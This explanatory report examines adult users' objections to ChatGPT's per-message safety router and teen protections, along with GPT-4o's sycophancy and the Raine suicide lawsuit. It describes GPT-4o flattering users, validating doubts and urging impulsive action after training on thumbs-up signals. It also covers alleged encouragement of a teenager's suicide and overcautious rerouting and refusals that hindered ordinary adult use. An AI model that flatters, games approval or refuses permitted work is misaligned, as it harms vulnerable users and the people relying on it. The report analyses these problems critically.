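# Adult users' objections to ChatGPT's safety routing and teen-protection rules

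## GPT-4o, its removal in August 2025, and the lawsuits over teenagers

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on several language models, the programs that write its replies, and paying subscribers can choose among them from a menu. In late September 2025, many adult subscribers found that ChatGPT sometimes answered emotional or sensitive messages with a more cautious model than the one they had picked. They had often picked GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner and a loyal following. OpenAI presented the switching as a safety measure. In the same weeks, it introduced new protections for teenagers, after the parents of a 16-year-old boy had sued the company over his death. Many adults concluded that OpenAI was treating them like children.

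### GPT-4o and its flattery

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so many people who started using ChatGPT in that period came to know it through GPT-4o. Users who liked the model talked mostly about its tone. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who relied on it for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance" and did not need "a pro coding model". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* includes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which another Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

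A model that comforts people can also be too ready to tell them what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 it got bad enough for OpenAI to withdraw an update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI came to believe that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

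The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It decided to launch based on the positive results, which it later called "the wrong call".

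The updated model had more serious faults than embarrassing praise. OpenAI reported that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and linked this behaviour to risks for mental health and to emotional over-reliance. The company also conceded that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice on a scale it had not seen a year earlier. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first and shorter statement, had offered users more control over how ChatGPT behaves where this was "safe and feasible", and most of the later dispute is about that condition.

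OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the company's concerns about the model continued after it withdrew one update. On August 4, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. When it removed the model three days later, OpenAI therefore had safety reasons to distrust GPT-4o in the same conversations its admirers valued it for.

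### The removal and the return

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. According to the release notes that Willison quoted, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models at the same time, with no transition period. Users who reopened old GPT-4o conversations found them running on GPT-5. Software developers could still use the older models through OpenAI's API, but ordinary customers lost access to them. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI jokingly had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which Wu lists among the things that damaged relations with the model's users.

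Within hours, complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and users on X posted under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) later analysed the first posts under that hashtag. Some users had lost a working routine built around the way GPT-4o usually responded. For others, it was closer to losing a companion. Both groups objected to the lack of warning.

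OpenAI quickly reversed the removal. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates the restored access to August 9. On August 12 Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. He also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on, and wrote, in a post Platformer reproduced, that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

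The restoration covered paying customers only, and this coloured what came next. GPT-4o was now something that people subscribed to get, and they had got it back by protesting. (OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.)

### The ordinary GPT-5 router

Some of the anger in August was about GPT-5's router, an automated system that is easy to confuse with the safety measure of September. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, which describes the models and their testing, lists a fast model for most questions, gpt-5-main, and a slower one for hard problems, gpt-5-thinking. The slower one is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The router chooses between them as messages arrive.

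The router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, how complex the request is, whether the answer requires tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". A request for a synonym would ordinarily go to the fast model and a complicated math problem to the reasoning model. OpenAI keeps training the router on evidence of whether its choices were right, including when users switch models manually. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of both models handle further requests.

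Altman defended this arrangement as convenient. He had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. But the router misdirected prompts at launch, and many users disliked being unable to choose a model themselves. Some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them, and Platformer's columnist thought nobody had much reason to trust a company to choose for its customers when it would always be tempted to pick the cheapest model. OpenAI fixed the faults and let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman also said ChatGPT would start to show which model had answered.

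By mid-August, subscribers could avoid the ordinary router by selecting GPT-4o, because that router sorted requests by difficulty and only among GPT-5 models. The safety router, which OpenAI announced on September 2, sorts messages by how sensitive they seem and can override the user's choice of model. That was a much larger intrusion for people who had just won GPT-4o back.

### The Raine lawsuit

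On August 26, 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's full return, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on April 11 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed by lawyers led by Jay Edelson, includes claims of wrongful death, negligence and defective design. The details below are allegations.

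The Raines allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to make people emotionally dependent on it. They point to a memory feature, on by default, that stored personal details and used them to shape later replies. They also cite the model's human-sounding expressions of empathy, its constant validation and its replies that invited another message. Their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant, eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day with it. His parents say the chatbot drew him away from his family and, when he wrote about suicide, gave him encouragement and information instead of stopping. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content and that ChatGPT had stored his age, but that no safeguard ever ended a conversation.

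They also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. As evidence that the testing was inadequate, the lawyers cite figures from the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o handled every request for self-harm instructions correctly when testers asked a single question, but its success rate fell to 73.5 percent in conversations that ran over several turns.

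Those two figures are the strongest part of the argument about design because they come from OpenAI. They show that GPT-4o did worse in the kind of exchange Adam had with it. The lawyers are inferring that OpenAI relied almost entirely on one-off questions in its testing, since the figures do not establish which tests the company ran before the 2024 launch.

Another piece of the lawyers' evidence, OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", is weaker than it looks. OpenAI was describing the update it released in late April, about two weeks after Adam's death. The company's remark that its staff had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy for a while is more relevant, because it bears on the version he used.

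OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the suit was filed. The post refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the Raines. OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and direct people to help, but admitted that these safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers, the programs that screen content, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

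OpenAI also reported that, by its own measure, GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. Without the underlying rates, it is unclear how often either model gave poor responses.

The admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations applies to adults as well as teenagers. One example in the post is of a person who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. OpenAI therefore had a reason to change how ChatGPT handled distress in adults, whatever it did about minors. Besides damages and stronger safeguards, the Raines wanted the court to order the narrower measures of age verification and parental controls, as Hendrix (2025) noted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

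The litigation has grown a great deal since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which had helped bring the Raine case, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Parental controls

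On September 29, 2025, OpenAI released the parental controls that the Raines had asked for and described them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts. The teenager's account then limits graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme ideals of beauty. Only the parent can lift these limits. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or switch off voice, memory and image generation.

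The system looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case, and OpenAI alerts the parents if the reviewers see acute distress. Thurrott reported that parents cannot read the conversations and that a teenager can unlink the account at any time, though the parent is then notified. The scheme therefore depends a good deal on the teenager's cooperation.

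None of this affected adults' accounts. Adults still had reason to see the controls and the rerouting of their messages as one policy, because OpenAI had introduced them together. It promised both parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations in the subtitle of its September 2 post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The controls went live two days after Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation. News coverage also linked the two, as in Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*.

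In its parental controls post, OpenAI also said it was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18. It would apply the teenage settings when it could not tell, so adults could be given them too. An adult whose messages were already going to a more cautious model could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI had taken them for a child. The main terms of the routing plan covered sensitive conversations and did not mention age as a trigger.

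These are the dates on which the rest of the dispute turns:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| April 25–28, 2025 | The flattering update reaches all users, and OpenAI begins to withdraw it |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| August 8–12, 2025 | Altman promises GPT-4o's return, then extends it to all paying users |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
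| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI announces safety routing and parental controls |
| September 16, 2025 | Altman publishes his post on teenagers' safety and adults' freedom |
| September 27, 2025 | Turley confirms that ChatGPT can switch models in mid-conversation |
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls go live |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

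## How the safety router worked and what users discovered

The safety router worked on single messages. For example, a subscriber might select GPT-4o, spend an evening planning a short story with it, and then write that they have been crying all week and can't see the point of anything. A classifier checks the message for signs that the conversation has turned sensitive. If it finds them, ChatGPT sends the message to a different model, which writes the reply. When the subscriber goes back to the story and asks for a title, the classifier may find nothing sensitive, and GPT-4o answers again.

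On September 27, Nick Turley said that routing happened "on a per-message basis", that the switch was temporary, and that OpenAI had "started testing" the system (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain what the classifier was meant to detect or what level of confidence triggered a switch.

The model that handled rerouted conversations changed within days. OpenAI had originally planned to use a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking. It trains these models through deliberative alignment, which teaches them the text of the safety rules and has them reason about those rules before answering. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick. They are also slow, which is a drawback when an upset user is waiting for a reply.

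On October 3, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, to respond better to users in distress. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it now handled their messages as well as the reasoning model did. From then on, GPT-5 Instant answered sensitive messages from anyone using Auto or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o.

Users knew the replacement model as gpt-5-chat-safety, a label they found in the technical data that came with rerouted replies. The label appears in neither the September 2 post nor Turley's statement, but it may refer to the version of GPT-5 that Turley said was "designed to handle these contexts with extra care". Users also found a second label, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for a model that The Decoder reported seemed to handle requests for something potentially illegal. Some of the switches people complained about may therefore have had nothing to do with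 emotion.

### What users could see and change

ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. Turley said it would name the active model if asked. This is a poor way to check, because the system routes each message separately, including the question. A user who suspected that another model had written the last reply could ask and get a truthful answer about the model handling the question instead.

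Users could also hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had produced an answer, a feature OpenAI had added in August, as The Decoder noted at the time. This was some help to people who already suspected a switch, but everyone else had to notice a change in tone.

ChatGPT also began labeling some of these replies. In a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported answers marked "GPT-5 used" in the middle of conversations where they had selected GPT-4o. The user could not tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or the label was wrong. The label was an improvement on having to ask which model had replied, but it didn't include a reason for the switch and appeared only with the finished reply, too late for the user to refuse the switch.

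Users could not turn the routing off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found no setting for it. In March 2026, OpenAI gave paying users a switch for automatic changes between its Instant and Thinking models, but the switch controls only the ordinary router.

It is also unclear how temporary the switches were in practice. One Plus subscriber wrote on the forum, under the title *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that long conversations moved to a restricted GPT-5 and stayed there whatever the topic. OpenAI's support staff reportedly told the subscriber that this was part of a "safety routing" test. The subscriber suspected a bug, but the classifier may also have taken earlier messages into account and kept flagging new ones, which would look like a lock to the user. One person's report is not enough to determine which explanation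 is correct.

### Was the router secret?

OpenAI announced the routing policy on September 2, more than three weeks before the protests, although critics accused it of introducing the router in secret. The company wrote that it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". This statement implied that users who chose GPT-4o might get a reply from a different model.

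Users could not have worked out when the routing would start. In a preview of its plans for the next 120 days, OpenAI wrote that it would begin "soon" but gave no date. The safety routing first appears in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on October 3, after users had found it and Turley had confirmed it.

The argument about scope is more evenly balanced. OpenAI's September 2 post mentioned signs of "acute distress", and Turley later spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which some users saw as a change of story. Strictly, it was not, because the post used the word "like" to present acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation. But readers reasonably assume that an example is typical. A person can write about grief, sex or a divorce every day without being in acute distress, and nothing in the post would have led that person to expect to be switched to a different model.

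OpenAI then went back to the narrower wording. Its October 3 notes again gave acute distress as the example, as did *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an overview it published that month. The overview covers routing separately from measures for young people, another sign that age was not the trigger. None of these texts lists the topics that would cause a switch.

OpenAI announced the routing plan in general terms in early September, so the plan itself was not secret. The charge of secrecy is mostly right about how OpenAI carried it out, though, because the announcement did little to help users who wondered, weeks later, which model had just answered them.

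### What Lex found

The most detailed evidence from users came from someone writing as Lex. On September 28, Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and the technical data attached to them. Three fields in the data mattered:

| Field | Value when a switch occurred | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| is_autoswitcher_enabled | true | Automatic switching was on |
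| auto_switcher_race_winner | autoswitcher | The automatic switch took effect |
| model_slug | gpt-5-chat-safety | The model that wrote the reply |

The fields are much better evidence than a feeling that ChatGPT had turned cold, because they recorded an actual change of model. A model's tone varies from one reply to the next, and a user who expects to be rerouted may think it has happened when it hasn't.

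Lex's messages were meant for GPT-5's Auto mode, so the analysis shows the safety router overriding the ordinary router but doesn't show a switch from GPT-4o. The evidence that the safety router also overrode a choice of GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's announcement, reports like those on the forum, and Turley's statement, which opened by acknowledging "the strong reactions to 4o responses".

Lex had given the chatbot a persona called Nexus, and several of the rerouted messages were friendly remarks to it. In one, Lex wrote only an appreciative "Mmm" and called something "a welcome one, Nexus". In another, Lex asked how Nexus's views differed from those of the underlying language model. Neither message contains any sign of a crisis.

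In the clearest example, Lex made the same harmless request for a summary twice, and only the message with praise and a pet name caused a switch. The selected GPT-5 model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

These examples show that the system caught some harmless messages, but they cannot show how often. All 48 exchanges came from one person's test, with one persona and a personal style of conversation, and the analysis concentrated on the messages that had triggered the safety model. To measure the error rate, a tester would need a broad sample of ordinary messages and a count of those that went through normally. Judging how well the router protected people would also require messages from people in real distress, to see how many it missed.

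The two requests also don't show what triggered the switch. The second added both praise and a name, and it came at a different point in the conversation. If the classifier also read earlier messages, their content could have mattered more than the praise or the name. Lex's conclusion that relational language caused the switch is plausible, but the claim that the data "prove" how the router decides goes too far. A better test, which Lex did not run, would start from identical conversations, change one element at a time and repeat each version many times.

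Lex also assumed that a switch on an affectionate message must be a mistake, but OpenAI may have intended it. A month later, OpenAI named emotional reliance on AI as one of three areas of its mental health work, alongside psychosis or mania and self-harm. If the router was also meant to detect attachment, a warm message to a named persona could have been close to its intended target. That would make the router less faulty and more intrusive than the September 2 post had suggested. OpenAI has not said whether attachment was a trigger.

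### OpenAI's results from October

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped write ideal answers, rate replies and advise on the company's approach to mental health. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 percent less common across the three areas.

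The numbers are encouraging, but they mostly measure the retrained model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, those of August 15 and October 3, on deliberately difficult test conversations. An automated grader checked whether each reply stayed within OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
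| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

That comparison did not test the router, because each version answered every test message and no system first had to decide which ones were sensitive. OpenAI chose cases its earlier models had handled badly, so the low August scores do not mean that the model failed most distressed users. But they help explain why OpenAI wanted to move sensitive conversations away from its default model in September.

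The estimates from real use do not separate the router's effect from the model's. OpenAI credited the improvement in conversations about psychosis and mania to its GPT-5 update. For suicide and self-harm, it credited both the improved model and "additional safeguards", which could have included rerouting.

In the October work, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the models' answers in difficult conversations and found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area. ChatGPT was by then sending sensitive messages from people who had selected GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant, so this supports OpenAI's belief that someone in real trouble would get a better answer after a switch. The clinicians did not always agree on what a good answer was, and their ratings matched 71 to 77 percent of the time.

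The comparison does not help assess cases like Lex's, in which a person who is fine asks for a summary and gets a different model. OpenAI did not report how many messages it rerouted or how many of those switches were justified.

### Why false alarms are likely

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At that rate, if a hypothetical detector caught 95 percent of these cases and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other users, about 94 percent of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

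Of a million cases, 700 are emergencies, and the detector catches 665 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,300, or 9,993 cases. That is about 15 false alarms for every emergency it catches.

The 0.07 percent figure counts users per week, but the router worked on individual messages. Someone in an emergency may also send many ordinary messages, so the share of messages that show signs of an emergency is smaller, which OpenAI estimated at 0.01 percent. With the same hypothetical detector, the ratio rises to about 105 to 1.

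The router presumably looked for more than psychosis and mania. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.03 percent suggest heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Some messages fall into more than one group, so the three groups together make up at most 0.09 percent of messages.

| What the detector looks for | Share of cases (OpenAI) | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | False alarms per true alarm |
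|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania, by user per week | 0.07% | 665 | 9,993 | 15 |
| Psychosis or mania, by message | 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| All three concerns, by message | at most 0.09% | 855 | 9,991 | 12 |

The detector's accuracy is made up, and the real router may have done much better or worse. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other messages instead of 1 percent, the ratio of 105 would fall to about 11. At the 1 percent rate, a person who sends 100 ordinary messages a week would see an average of one needless switch a week, so heavy users could run into the router often.

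OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote about how it measures these conversations. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," it wrote. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds. OpenAI compared the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A high ratio of false alarms to real emergencies means that most people who noticed a switch were probably in no danger, even if the system was working about as well as OpenAI could expect. The router could still be worthwhile, because a false alarm gives the user one reply from a model they did not choose, while a missed emergency could lead to a death.

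### Whether it still operates

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was removing automatic switching to reasoning models on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, and making GPT-5.2 Instant the default. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT also stopped routing messages showing psychological distress to specialised models on those plans, and that OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better safety scores. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the ordinary router.

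It is less clear what happened to safety routing for those subscribers. Their original complaint no longer applied after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain no further entry on safety routing up to August 2026, but they also leave out the December change, so they may have left out later changes too.

By May 2026, OpenAI was describing a different approach. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. The work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The post does not mention switching models. This time OpenAI checked the effect on everyday chats, and found that users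 had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, describes switches to another model when a subscriber reaches a usage limit and extra checks on risky biology and cybersecurity requests, but doesn't mention rerouting emotional or sensitive messages. OpenAI tells users who select GPT-5.6 Sol that their conversation will stay on GPT-5.6, but this assurance concerns the move to GPT-6, not safety routing. OpenAI has therefore not made clear to paying users whether a sensitive message can still override their choice of model.

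## What the protesters objected to, and how well their claims hold up

People protested against the routing for different reasons. Some felt cheated as customers, some resented being treated like children or psychiatric patients, and some had lost something they relied on for writing, company or coping with a disability. The evidence for some of these complaints is much better than for others.

### Paying for one model and getting another

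The Change.org petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* makes the commercial complaint most plainly. Its organisers wrote that many people paid for Plus specifically to use GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's help pages still offered it to paying users. They said GPT-5 was answering these users instead, "often after just one message". When they asked OpenAI's support staff whether this was a bug, the staff said it was expected behaviour.

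OpenAI does not dispute that GPT-5 answered some of these messages. The petition's claim that this happened "routinely" is harder to check, because without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 answered a few of a typical subscriber's messages each month or most of them.

The replacement may also have been a less capable model. In November 2025, The Decoder reported that people who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were getting replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". OpenAI uses "mini" for smaller versions of its models. The clinicians who preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-4o's in October were not rating a mini model, so their preference may not apply to these replies.

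### Notice and consent

The petition's organisers also wrote that OpenAI had made no public announcement, which overlooks the September 2 post and the statement by Turley that Willison reproduced. Their objection to "hidden switches" is fairer.

A company can announce a policy without its users consenting to it. Companies often change their products without asking each customer, but OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back in August so that people could choose it. Six weeks later, it was overriding that choice and gave users no setting to refuse. In a livestream on October 28, Altman conceded that the company had not handled the routing well (OpenAI, 2025).

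Some of the protesters' later accounts overstate OpenAI's secrecy. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (February 10, 2026) accuses the company's leaders of staying silent while users discovered the router between September 25 and 28, even though it quotes the explanation Turley gave on September 27.

### Treated as children, or as patients

During the October livestream, a user asked Altman to drop the "paternalistic policy" and "stop treating us like children". In August, before the router launched, one of the people whose posts Lai collected had already expressed similar resentment, comparing OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches a plate away and tells the child what it really wanted.

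Age was not a stated trigger for the router, so comparing users to patients is more accurate than comparing them to children. The system treated an emotional message as a possible symptom and sent it to a model trained to handle distress.

The best record of what users said triggered the routing comes from a question-and-answer session that OpenAI held on Reddit in November to promote GPT-5.1, which it had billed as "warmer, more conversational". Within hours the thread had more than 1,200 comments and over 1,300 downvotes, and most of the replies were sharply critical. The Decoder reported that users said ChatGPT had switched models when they vented about work, made emotional statements with no suicidal intent, used harmless romantic language or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some compared the newer models to a therapist trying too hard to keep an emotional distance.

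OpenAI's staff answered only a small fraction of the questions, though the company said Reddit may have hidden some answers because users had downvoted them heavily. It promised to work on the feedback.

These are users' own descriptions of their messages, and readers could not check them against the full conversations. The Dungeons & Dragons cases may also have involved a different safeguard from the one for emotional messages. Still, the list resembles the switches Lex documented in September. The Decoder cautioned that the forum attracts unusually engaged and technical users, while most people never choose a model. The session therefore shows that users were still complaining seven weeks after Turley's statement, but not how many ChatGPT users shared the complaint.

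On November 6, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote "I hope it dies soon". Wu cites the post, which was later deleted, as part of the controversy. The post made it easier to believe that OpenAI looked down on the people it was rerouting, but it isn't evidence about the router's accuracy.

### Creative work

A writer who builds up a story with one model over weeks gets used to its voice, and even a competent reply from another model can break the tone. In one post in Lai's collection, a user called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and described its sudden loss as "a huge blow". The post was about the model's removal in August, but rerouting could cause the same problem one message at a time.

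OpenAI has accepted part of this complaint. In its retirement notice of January 29, 2026, it said it had restored GPT-4o partly because users needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to newer models (OpenAI, 2026). It also listed "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" among the problems it still had to fix. The wider claim that GPT-4o wrote better rests on users' preferences. Those are a good reason to want a particular model, but they don't establish that it was better for writers in general.

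### Companionship and disability support

In the Reddit session, neurodivergent users said they had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and get through the day, and that blocked content and overcautious replies had made it harder to use. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against people who were safe and only wanted to "vent/unmask in chat". An unannounced change of model, even for one message, could be a real obstacle for someone who depends on predictable responses.

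Clinicians interviewed in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought users could plausibly benefit from a chatbot and feel its loss. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts, and that some could grieve for it as they would for a friend. She was speaking generally, so her comments don't show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed such users.

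The #keep4o movement ran its own survey of 604 people. Among respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 79 percent said the routing had made it harder or impossible to use. The movement also reported that 47 percent of this group had therapists who viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and that none had a therapist who viewed it negatively.

Advocates ran the survey and published the results three days before GPT-4o's removal, as part of a campaign to stop it. People who had given up on GPT-4o, or whom it had harmed, had little reason to take part. The therapists' opinions are second-hand. The least believable result, that GPT-5.2 met these users' needs in 0 percent of cases, suggests that the respondents were committed GPT-4o supporters more than a cross-section of disabled users.

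The movement also compared the improvement respondents reported in their lives to the effect of antidepressants. The survey cannot support this, because researchers measure a drug's effect by comparing people who take it with similar people who don't, and the movement offered no such comparison group. The survey does provide evidence that some disabled people found the routing a serious problem, which OpenAI could have investigated with a proper sample.

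### Are the newer models colder?

Many #keep4o posts described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic. The most direct test of that complaint is by Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist scripted 14 emotionally difficult conversations, with subjects that included grief, panic attacks and falling in love with a chatbot. The researchers sent the same ten user messages in each conversation to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and repeated every conversation five times. This produced 2,100 replies. An automated judge, itself a language model working from clinical guidelines, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, including these:

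| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis but somewhat more likely to give advice that should have been left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher for advice safety, with 9.68 against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

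Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally produced striking insights that people remembered. Their data give this guess little support, because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either.

The study also can't rule out that the newer models felt colder in ChatGPT. The researchers used models from OpenAI's API, and GPT-5-mini is not the model most subscribers were complaining about. They told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in the models' default warmth. An automated judge made by the first author's company rated the replies, and no human did. A model could also score highly for recognising someone's feelings and still lack the playfulness or affection that a user had enjoyed.

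OpenAI accepted that its newer models had a different manner. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, it acknowledged that some subscribers preferred that model's "conversational style and warmth", and said this had led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm to later models. In October it had also trained GPT-5 to discourage emotional reliance, which an attached user could easily find cold. Users had good reason to say that ChatGPT's manner had changed, but the evidence does not show that newer models were worse at understanding distress.

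### What the #keep4o posts were about

The movement cites Lai's study most confidently, but the study cannot measure reactions to the safety router because its posts date from August 6 to 14, 2025, six weeks before users discovered the routing. It covers 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. About 13 percent of the posts showed practical dependence on GPT-4o and 27 percent showed emotional attachment. Some showed both.

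Lai also found that people who complained of losing a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Rights-based language appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 percent of those that did not. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and protests about grief or betrayal.

Among posts with coercive words such as "forced", the share with rights-based language rose to 51.6 percent, but only 31 posts had coercive words. Lai detected both kinds of language with lists of words and phrases, and someone writing about lost choice is already close to the subject of rights, so the link is less surprising than it may look. Lai does not present it as cause and effect, but the #keep4o movement does, claiming that a user whose agency OpenAI violates is "twice as likely to join the collective resistance". Lai compared only posts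 under a protest hashtag, so the study has no data on who joins a protest and who doesn't.

Wu's study from August 2026 does cover the routing. It takes in 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 1, 2025 and March 31, 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small relative of the model at issue, to sort them by theme and by what they asked for. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 7.9 percent were mainly about routing, safety filters and other changes to how the model behaved. Nearly half made some specific demand:

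| Demand | Share of posts making any demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain and take responsibility for its decisions | 46% |
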